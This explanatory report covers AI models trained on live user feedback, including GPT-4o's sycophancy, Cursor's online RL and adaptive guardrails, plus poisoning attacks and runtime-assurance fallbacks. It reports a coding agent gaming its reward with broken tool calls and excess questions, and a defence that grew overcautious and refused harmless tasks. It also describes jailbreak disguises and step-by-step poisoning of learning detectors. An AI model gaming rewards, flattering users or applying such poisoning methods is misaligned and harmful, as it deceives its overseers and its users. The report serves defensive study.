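The rollback achieved less than it seemed to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT during or around this period. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how much of the harm a less flattering model would have prevented.

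A larger change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does. OpenAI therefore scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training to reduce it. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

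A model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on similar scores, so outside tests are more informative. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT by having another model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants pasted that model's messages into ChatGPT by hand, for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios, and graded the replies. They rated the strength of each instance of flattery from 1 to 3.

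The average total sycophancy score per turn fell 53 percent, from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5, according to figures in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues describe the remainder as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, though the true count could be lower because one strong instance can add as many as 3 points. GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter its user than to push back. The sample was small, and the graders agreed only moderately.

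They also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In August, the version of GPT-5 available to developers showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good on these scenarios. By early October, the proportions had reversed. OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model might explain the difference. OpenAI created new test sets for that update and published a comparison with the August version, which is some evidence that its release process had improved.

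A release test that uses only a company's website or only its programming interface (API) could also miss sycophancy that appears on the other. Klem and Peters put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.3 and three rivals through both the consumer websites and the APIs that most researchers use. Answers on the websites were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times as high, which would raise a rate of 50 percent to 88 percent. But when DeepSeek's model was given each side of the same quarrel separately, it told both people they were not at fault in 43 percent of cases on the website and 82.3 percent through the API.

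A Stanford study repeated tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models released since mid-2024, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report of November 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared from newer models, but three had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

OpenAI has shown that it can make a model flatter less once it measures flattery. There is much less evidence on whether its managers would now hold back an update that users love, partly because a cancelled launch usually leaves no public trace. The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. User preferences also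 kept shaping the product through GPT-5's router, which chose the model that answered each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor first tried live training on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

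0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25 percent. The real reward is more complicated. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. If users gave it as many openings as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from interrupting people less.

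Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains it on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant loss of performance, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours.

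Updating a model quickly makes each update more reliable, because the data are more likely to come from the version being updated. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and waiting times by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and Cursor gave no margins of error.

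Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a garbled command. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task that the agent completes 20 percent of the time, a valid attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken tool call effectively scores 0, because the example never reaches training. The agent therefore began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

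The other exploit was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Programmers often want such questions, but the reward never penalised asking too many. Without intervention, the share of responses containing an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

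In both cases, opting out scored better than trying and failing. Tab's designers rewarded silence on purpose and set the point at which it scored better, whereas in Composer the same incentive appeared by accident. The online shop could make this mistake too if its agent loses points only for bad refunds, because the agent could avoid the penalty by asking every customer for one more photograph.

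### Do real users keep a model honest?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, since every step between a user's action and the reward may contain a gap it can exploit, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A simulated test records a higher score when the model cheats, while "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

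That condition is hard to meet, and neither of Cursor's two cases met it. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples before users' reactions could affect training. In both cases, engineers had to fix the reward before the behaviour stopped.

The GPT-4o case counts more heavily against the argument because users' reactions did reach the training process and favoured the fault. Experiments suggest that a preference for agreeable chatbots is common. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, reports a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again, although those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people in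 which one conversation with a flattering AI made people surer that they were right, less willing to apologise and more trusting of that AI.

Even so, users exposed the GPT-4o fault within two days, as Cursor's argument implies they would, though through public complaints rather than ratings. A thumbs-up records only whether one reply pleased one person, but people who compared many replies could see that ChatGPT called users geniuses indiscriminately. The fault was also extreme. The March version's flattery was milder and provoked much less outcry, and that version stayed in use.

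Programmers can check an AI assistant's work better than people seeking personal advice can, because bad code often fails to run. An edit that survives in a project is therefore stronger evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. But code with a security hole can run normally for months, and an edit counts as a success until someone finds a fault in it.

Waiting longer for feedback would catch more of these faults, but it conflicts with Cursor's five-hour release cycle. OpenAI took about five days to release its update, recognise the problem and finish the rollback. Cursor could release 24 versions in that time.

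### Learned faults, bad instructions and broken software

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual warning about learning from users. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. Tay shows how quickly hostile users can find a weakness, but it is poor evidence of how much a model learns from them, because some of the worst messages were text that users had asked it to repeat.

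In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X. In its public apology, xAI blamed an update to software outside the language model. For 16 hours, the update restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then echoed users' extremist posts. If this account is right, the weights did not change, and xAI could end the problem by removing the old code. Outsiders cannot fully check this account because only xAI has the records.

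Operators can often separate these causes by experiment. If the shop's agent starts insulting customers, staff can replay the same messages with last week's instructions and software, then with last week's model. If the insults stop when staff restore the old instructions, retraining the model would waste effort.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how widely a learned habit can spread. The company investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Investigators later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, making them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

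The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the personality's playful style, not user ratings. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, but during training the habit of mentioning these creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate outside it. Later models then picked up the habit from training on model-written answers.

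OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress mentions of goblins. Returning to the previous version would not have helped much, because the habit had built up over several model generations. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but a less visible habit could spread in the same way.

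## Can a defence learn from attacks without being corrupted?

Most of the users who taught ChatGPT to flatter them meant no harm, but a guardrail that learns in use learns partly from people trying to defeat it. Attackers will find wordings that a fixed guardrail does not recognise, but if the guardrail learns from whatever arrives, they can feed it data chosen to teach it what they want. Security researchers call this poisoning.

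Several adaptive defences from 2025 and 2026 have learned to stop new attacks quickly, with little loss of performance elsewhere. Their tests provide much less evidence about how they handle attackers who target the learning itself. The clearest analysis of that problem is older and concerns much simpler detectors.

### Why fixed guardrails fall behind

A guardrail learns to recognise harm in the forms that appear in its training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail, and it caught 72. They then disguised the same requests with three jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its developers have ruled out. The guardrail caught 50 when a template split each request into fragments for the model to join, 20 when the request sat inside program code, and 12 when they encoded it in Base64, which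 turns text into a string of letters and digits.

Attackers who can try again do even better. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with and without Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from the same family. Against plain harmful requests, the guardrail cut the attack success rate from 25.9 to 2.8 percent. It helped much less against two automated attackers that rewrote their requests after each failure. One succeeded 98 percent of the time without the guardrail and 97.9 percent with it. The other's success rate fell from 50 to 39.9 percent.

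A request can also be harmful in a new way without any disguise. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor learns from its customers about such gaps in its guardrail. A bank, for example, might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling because nobody had trained it on that subject. Sangfor's staff used to close these gaps by hand, taking 40 to 90 hours for each and closing three or four a month.

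### Retraining the guardrail

In April 2026, Sangfor handed most of this work to a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). It retrains a small guardrail model with 1.7 billion weights whenever a new threat gets past the current version:

1. Security staff confirm the threat, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. Language models write some 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
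3. Another program spends three hours removing faulty examples. It keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or hesitates over, and a smaller number of easy ones.
4. The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the data kept from all rounds so far. This takes about six hours.
5. Automatic tests determine whether the new version goes live, needs more training or needs new data.

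A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needs an extra stage of reinforcement learning. People only have to confirm the threat at the start and take over if the system fails twice. Between April and June, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

Ming and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages that a guardrail catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

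F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for six of the 15 threats. The last column gives the scores of AdaptiveGuard, the guardrail that Yang and colleagues built. A guardrail that blocks everything catches every attack but gets a low F1 score, because most of its alarms are false.

| Threat | SESG before any update | After the update for this threat | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
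|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

Sangfor chose the six threats and drew the tests from its own traffic, which favours its system. But the final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of jailbreaks that the team reproduced from other researchers' papers and had not used in training.

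Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where its customers operate, and one category covers false statements about which country a territory belongs to. Eight public guardrails scored between 0 and 27 on that category, probably partly because their developers weren't trying to block such statements. Retraining makes a guardrail better at blocking whatever its operator has confirmed as harmful, but other people may not agree that blocking it makes anyone safer.

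False alarms fell along with missed threats. Before any update, the guardrail caught 43 percent of harmful gambling requests and wrongly blocked 18 percent of harmless ones on the same subject. After the gambling update, it caught 99 percent and wrongly blocked 1.5 percent. With role-play, the guardrail was at first too cautious. It already caught 97 percent of harmful requests, but it also blocked two-thirds of harmless ones, and the update cut that share to 1.7 percent. The harmless half of the gambling training data consists entirely of legitimate requests about gambling, so the guardrail can't do well by blocking the whole topic.

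SESG lost little of its earlier training, mainly because each round trains on the data from earlier rounds. Between the first and last versions, scores rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by a quarter of a point on the sixth.

The release rule would allow worse results than these. A new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The system measures that loss against the version being replaced, so small approved losses could add up, as in the earlier example of the shop's guardrail. No large loss has built up so far, but the score for classical Chinese fell in three successive versions, from 96.7 to 95.2, before the next version restored it.

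AdaptiveGuard is lighter and uses no human confirmation. Its model has only 137 million weights and measures how far each message lies from its training data. If a message is unusual enough, the system trains on it at once, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones alone. In tests with ten kinds of jailbreak, it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Its F1 score on ordinary messages afterwards was 85, whereas retraining all the weights lowered it to 80.

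In the table's comparison, this approach fails on false territorial claims and misinformation about physical dangers. Both look like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard's detector did not flag them and the guardrail learned nothing from them.

Its tests of new attacks also leave out false alarms. They count only how many disguised harmful requests the guardrail caught, so a guardrail that blocked every odd-looking message would get a perfect score. Every message that triggered an update in the experiment was a real attack, which would rarely be true in practice. The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report imply that the detector flagged 95.5 percent of attacks and about 3.5 percent of ordinary messages. Suppose 100 of a company's next 100,000 messages are new attacks. The detector would flag about 95 of them, along with about 3,500 harmless messages. If the system labelled all of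 these as attacks, more than 97 percent of its training examples would be wrong. It is worth spending two hours of a person's time on each threat to avoid that.

### Adding rules to a fixed guardrail

The second design leaves the guardrail's weights unchanged and gives it a memory of written rules. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) builds these rules from mistakes that users report. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into general rules, such as one that allows people in confidential jobs to share information that is already public. If similar cases have received opposite corrections, the system also writes narrower local rules for them. For each new case, the system retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the guardrail's prompt. If it finds none, the guardrail decides as it would without the memory.

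Kim and colleagues simulated five or ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. The guardrail received corrections only for its own mistakes. Its average F1 score on separate test cases rose from 81.8 to 96.2, or to 93.1 without local rules. These scores average the results for allowed and refused cases, so they reflect false alarms but don't show how often they occurred. Forgetting is easier to undo than in a retrained model, because deleting the memory restores the original guardrail.

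Self-Evolving Defense (SED) applies a similar idea to the agent itself. After each task, a judge reads the full record of what the agent did. In the experiments, the judge was the same language model as the agent. If the judge finds that an attack succeeded, the system stores the episode and writes a rule for what to check and how to respond. It groups related rules under more general ones, so that a new variant of an attack may still match a general rule. For each new task, it retrieves three rules and the general ones above them.

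For an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SED cut one persistent attacker's success rate from 98 to 17.8 percent and the other's from 50 to 7.8 percent. In a prompt injection test, it cut the success rate from 49 to 0.4 percent, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. In one run of 100 harmful requests, the attacker needed a median of 11.5 attempts per success against SED, compared with three against the undefended agent. Most of the early successes came while the memory was still empty, because the system can learn from an attack only after it has happened.

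SED also made the agent worse at harmless work. After 11 harmful episodes, it had written 14 rules. When Le and colleagues applied these to a separate set of harmless tasks, the refusal rate rose from 0 to 5.1 percent and the agent's score fell from 66.9 to 64.7. When the memory kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1. In one of these tasks, the agent had a legitimate reason to pay an investigator through an anonymous website. The judge marked such steps as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. SED stores only harmful episodes, so when it wrongly refuses a task, it has no record that could correct the rule. LiSA can learn both from harmful actions it wrongly allowed and from harmless ones it wrongly blocked.

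Le and colleagues also tested how much continued learning helped. They let SED learn from the first 100 harmful requests, then froze its memory while a persistent attacker continued. In this run, which used a different model, 23.4 percent of attacks succeeded without SED, 13.4 percent with the frozen memory and 9.4 percent with a memory that kept learning. The frozen memory kept 10 of the 14 percentage points of improvement. An operator could reasonably accept the smaller improvement to have a list of rules that people have read and that no attacker can add to.

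### Adding a specialist

The third design divides the work among several small guardrails. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, in which a router model reads each conversation and sends it to one or more of five specialists, for subjects such as cybersecurity or the actions of AI agents. The router can also classify a conversation as safe and send it to no specialist. When a new kind of threat appears, developers train one more specialist, leave the others unchanged and retrain the router on a 20 percent sample of data from every subject.

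On data similar to its training set, RouteGuard barely beat the best single guardrail, with an F1 score of 72.2 against 71.8 for naming the right kind of harm. The gap was wider on conversations from two sources held out of training, at 53.0 against 46.4. Specialisation helped most with agents' actions, where a specialist scored 94.4 and a single guardrail of the same size scored 80.6.

Mo and colleagues tested forgetting by introducing the five subjects one after another. Single guardrails trained on each new subject in turn became worse at naming the kind of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of this ability. The comparison is somewhat unequal because RouteGuard's router saw old data at every step and the single guardrails did not. Results from SESG, which trains one model on old and new data together, suggest that some of RouteGuard's advantage came from the old data.

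Freezing the specialists also limits the damage that a poisoned one can do. The system combines the specialists' alarms, so a poisoned specialist can raise false alarms or miss threats in its own subject, but it can't cancel another's alarm. The router has no such protection, because if it learns to treat a certain kind of message as safe, no specialist sees those messages, even if the specialists have kept their skills.

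### Shifting what counts as normal

None of these experiments involved an attacker trying to teach the defence something false. Network security researchers had studied such attacks more than a decade earlier, using detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything too different.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009, *Antidote*) poisoned a detector that uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns of variation in data. Their "boiling frog" attack, also described in their *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, works across several rounds of retraining. The attacker adds a little junk traffic in the first period and slightly more in each later one, keeping each increase small compared with what the detector last learned to accept. By the time the real attack begins, the detector treats traffic of that size as normal.

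This works because small increases compound. If a detector raises an alarm only when traffic exceeds last week's level by 10 percent, doubling the traffic overnight will trigger it, but an attacker who adds 9 percent a week will double the traffic in about eight weeks without an alarm (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99). This is the drift towards the boundary that Rasmussen described, except that the attacker causes it deliberately.

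Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out how much effort such an attack takes against a very simple detector. The detector represents each message as a point and calculates the centre, or mean, of the *n* points in its data. It accepts any message within a distance *r* of the centre, adds it to the data and recalculates the centre.

An attacker who wants the detector to accept some distant point does best by placing each new message at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The first such message lies at distance *r* from the centre and is one of *n* + 1 points, so it moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1). The next moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), because the detector now holds one more point. After *i* messages, the centre has moved by

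*r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≈ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

To move it by one radius, the attacker needs ln(1 + *i*/*n*) = 1, which gives *i* = (e − 1)*n*, or about 1.72*n* messages. Each further radius takes more messages than the last, because each new message has less effect as the detector's history grows.

A detector with that much history also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Many systems therefore keep the update rate fixed at 1/*n*, so that old data gradually lose their influence. Each of the attacker's messages then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, however many came before, so moving it by one radius takes *n* messages. The table compares the two rules for a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

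| Distance the centre moves | Messages needed if the detector keeps all its data | Messages needed at a fixed update rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Faster adaptation makes the attack easier. If the operator doubles the update rate so that the detector can follow new customers' habits, the figures in the last column halve.

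These calculations assume that the attacker sends all the new messages. Honest ones pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the messages, and the centre has moved by a distance *D*. On average, each new message pushes the centre forward by *νr*/*n* through the attacker's share and pulls it back by (1 − *ν*)*D*/*n* through everyone else's. The two balance when

*D* = *r* × *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

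On average, the centre never moves past that point, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5 percent of the traffic can shift it by about 0.05 radii, and one who controls 20 percent can shift it by 0.25 radii. Shifting it by a full radius takes half of all traffic.

Kloft and Laskov checked the limit with real requests to a web server and 20 types of known attack. In one case, their formula predicted that poisoning would succeed only if the attacker controlled at least 15.2 percent of the traffic. In simulation, poisoning succeeded at 16 percent and failed at 14 percent. Across all 20 types, the attacker needed to control between 5 and 15 percent of the traffic.

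Whether that is a lot depends on how the operator divides the data. If the online shop receives 10,000 refund claims a week, 10 percent is 1,000, which a fraudster would struggle to send unnoticed. But if the guardrail learns separately for each type of product, and customers make only 50 claims a week about garden lamps, a fraudster can pass 10 percent by sending six more. Newly covered threats pose the same problem, since the system has few honest examples of them.

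A guardrail built from a language model has no single centre or radius, so these figures don't apply to it. The trade-off probably does, because any method that gives more weight to recent data gives more weight to whoever supplied it. Attackers also don't need access to the training database, because anyone can contribute to the sources that often supply it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which extends the analysis to a more complex kind of classifier, notes that security teams often collect malware for training from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy systems that invite attack.

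SESG has similar openings for an attacker, because Sangfor's staff gather new attack techniques from customers, security forums and recent papers. Ming and colleagues say they deliberately keep the human confirmation step, partly because it makes the system hard to poison. That seems right, but they report no test of it. A mistake at this step would also spread widely. The system turns as few as 30 examples into about 4,000, so each original example can influence more than 130 training examples. The program that checks their labels takes its definition of harm from the same description.

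### Provoking false alarms

Attackers can also try to make the defence block honest people, rather than get harmful messages past it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, distinguish poisoning from the "red herring" attack, in which someone sends junk that sets off so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off. A fixed detector is vulnerable to this too, but if the detector learns, attackers can also teach it to raise false alarms on honest messages.

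Suppose fraudsters send the shop 60 crude refund claims that all mention the same courier, intending the guardrail to catch every one. If 40 honest customers also mention that courier in their claims during the week, 60 percent of the claims that mention it are fraudulent. A guardrail that learns to block any claim more likely than not to be fraudulent could then block all 40 honest ones. When those customers complain, the shop's staff will probably loosen the guardrail or turn it off, and the fraudsters can then submit the claims they want paid.

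SESG's training method offers some protection, because it would generate legitimate claims about the same courier and train the guardrail to tell the two apart. SED seems more exposed. Its memory grew too strict even on harmless tasks with no attacker present, and SED adds new rules whenever the judge finds harm. An attacker who can make the agent act harmfully during a common kind of task might therefore cause SED to add a rule that obstructs that task for everyone.

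False alarms can also help operators detect poisoning. When an attacker drags the centre of a detector towards a target, honest messages on the opposite side fall outside the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov show that an attacker who must keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit can move the centre only so far. An operator can enforce such a limit by testing the detector on a sample of known honest messages after each update, and stopping the updates if it rejects too many. The sample must be separate from the detector's training data, or it will drift with the detector.

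Attackers who can push the false-alarm rate over the limit can use this safeguard to stop the defence from learning, which turns it back into a fixed guardrail. A fixed guardrail is still better than a defence that has learned something false, provided that staff notice and investigate.

### How many reports make a rule?

LiSA relies on reports from users, who may be mistaken or dishonest, so it checks how much evidence supports a general rule before showing it to the guardrail. A success rate alone would be misleading, because a rule that has never been contradicted scores 100% whether it has one confirmation or twenty.

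LiSA treats a rule's reliability, *θ*, as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and starts by assuming that every value is equally likely. After *s* confirmations and *c* contradictions, the probabilities of the different values follow a beta distribution:

*θ* ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

LiSA then scores the rule by the low end of this distribution, the value *q* that the true reliability has only a 5 percent chance of falling below. If nobody has contradicted the rule, the chance that *θ* is below *q* is *q*^(*s* + 1). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

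*q* = 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

| Confirmations, with no contradictions | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

A rule needs a score of at least 0.55 to be accepted, which it reaches at the fifth confirmation if it has no contradictions. A rule with one contradiction needs seven confirmations, and a rule with five contradictions needs about 15.

Random errors rarely get past this gate. If each report has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of five wrong reports in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. As more reports arrive, the correct ones soon contradict a false rule. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing randomly chosen corrections. With 20 percent reversed, LiSA's F1 score fell from 96.2 to 91.7, compared with 85.4 without the gate and 88.3 with a gate based on the simple success rate.

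The formula counts every report as a separate piece of evidence. If one fraudster files five false reports from five accounts, the reports all agree and produce the same score, 0.61, as reports from five honest customers. The five false reports provide about as much evidence as one report, just as Kohli's nine AI judges provided about as much as two independent votes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, which their simulation did not cover.

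Two details of the design could make a coordinated attack easier. The first is that LiSA groups all the mistakes reported on one day, and counts the reports in that group that call for the same decision as a new rule's first confirmations, even if they concern different subjects. On a quiet day, five false reports that something should have been allowed could put a new rule into use the next morning. The second is that local rules bypass the gate. LiSA writes one wherever similar cases have opposite corrections, and one report on each side is enough. A fraudster could therefore trigger a local rule by filing a false report that contradicts an honest customer's report of a similar case. Nothing would stop that rule from reaching the guardrail, although the guardrail would be shown how few reports supported it and might rightly ignore it.

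The shop could make such attacks harder by counting each customer once, ignoring reports from new accounts, and waiting for evidence that fraudsters don't control, such as a bank's confirmation that a payment was genuine. Each measure also slows learning from honest reports. If the shop counted customers instead of reports, five complaints from one account would score 0.22 and have no effect, but a gang with twenty stolen accounts would still reach 0.87.

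## Can fixed limits contain a component that keeps changing?

An adaptive defence depends on what it has learned, which attackers can influence. Aircraft and robot engineers often accept instead that one component is unpredictable or will keep changing, and surround it with a simple mechanism that does not learn. If the mechanism works, the system stays within its limits however the component behaves.

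### A trusted monitor and a simple fallback

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

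*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches control from an unverified component to a verified fallback when the system nears a limit. The pilot was the unverified component, since nobody can prove that a pilot will stay conscious. A neural network could fill the same role.

A common design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. It has four parts:

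- The primary controller does the normal work. It can be a person, a neural network or any other component that engineers cannot fully verify.
- The backup controller carries out a simple safe response, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
- The monitor checks whether the system is close to a state from which the backup could no longer save it.
- The switch decides which controller's commands take effect.

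Unlike a redundant part, which does the same job as the original, a Simplex backup can be much cruder than the component it replaces. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers who have verified the backup, the monitor and the switch need not repeat that work when the primary controller changes. This is a great advantage when a developer retrains a model every few hours, because the same proof covers every version. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design as a practical complement to testing and proof when a realistic learned system cannot be completely verified.

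### Braking in time

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore call a state safe only if the system can stay within its limits from then on.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The backup controller can brake at 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the first braking. If the speed holds during that delay, the car needs

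20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

But the learner is still in control during the half-second, and it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The car would then cover 10.25 m before braking and reach 21 m/s, so it needs

10.25 + 21² / (2 × 5) = 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m

or about 54.4 m. If the designers had set the monitor to act at 50 m, the car could hit the obstacle at 6.6 m/s, or about 24 km/h. The limit must therefore assume the worst action that the learner could take, however rarely it does so in tests. Retraining does not affect the calculation as long as the engine still cannot exceed 2 m/s².

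The proof also relies on an assumption about road conditions, and it no longer applies if rain reduces braking to 3 m/s². The car then needs almost 84 m to stop, so a monitor that acts at 54.35 m would let it hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h, even though the monitor and the switch worked as designed.

Engineers can allow for this by planning for a range of braking strengths. The car would then start braking at 84 m even on dry roads, and its passengers would put up with many unnecessary stops. The designers of Auto GCAS had to choose a similar margin. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Their choices and ratings led the researchers to conclude that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

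### Shields and barrier functions

A Simplex switch takes control away from the learner altogether. A shield blocks only those actions that could lead to a forbidden state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training starts, using a coarse model of the environment. A program treats safety as a game between the system and its surroundings, and finds the set *W* of all states from which the system can avoid forbidden states for ever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield's condition is

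allow an action only if every state it could lead to is in *W*

Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of power away from its charger. It has six units of charge, uses one per step, and is four steps from the charger. It may take one step further away, because it will then have five units left for a five-step return. The shield blocks a second such step, even though the robot would still have four units left, because the return would then take six.

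The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct the action it chooses. Either way, the guarantee covers the learner's early mistakes as well as its final behaviour, provided the coarse model includes everything the real environment might do.

Control barrier functions apply a similar idea to quantities that change smoothly, such as speed and height. Engineers choose a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call *h* a control barrier function if some available action *u* always satisfies

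rate of change of *h*(*x*) under *u* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

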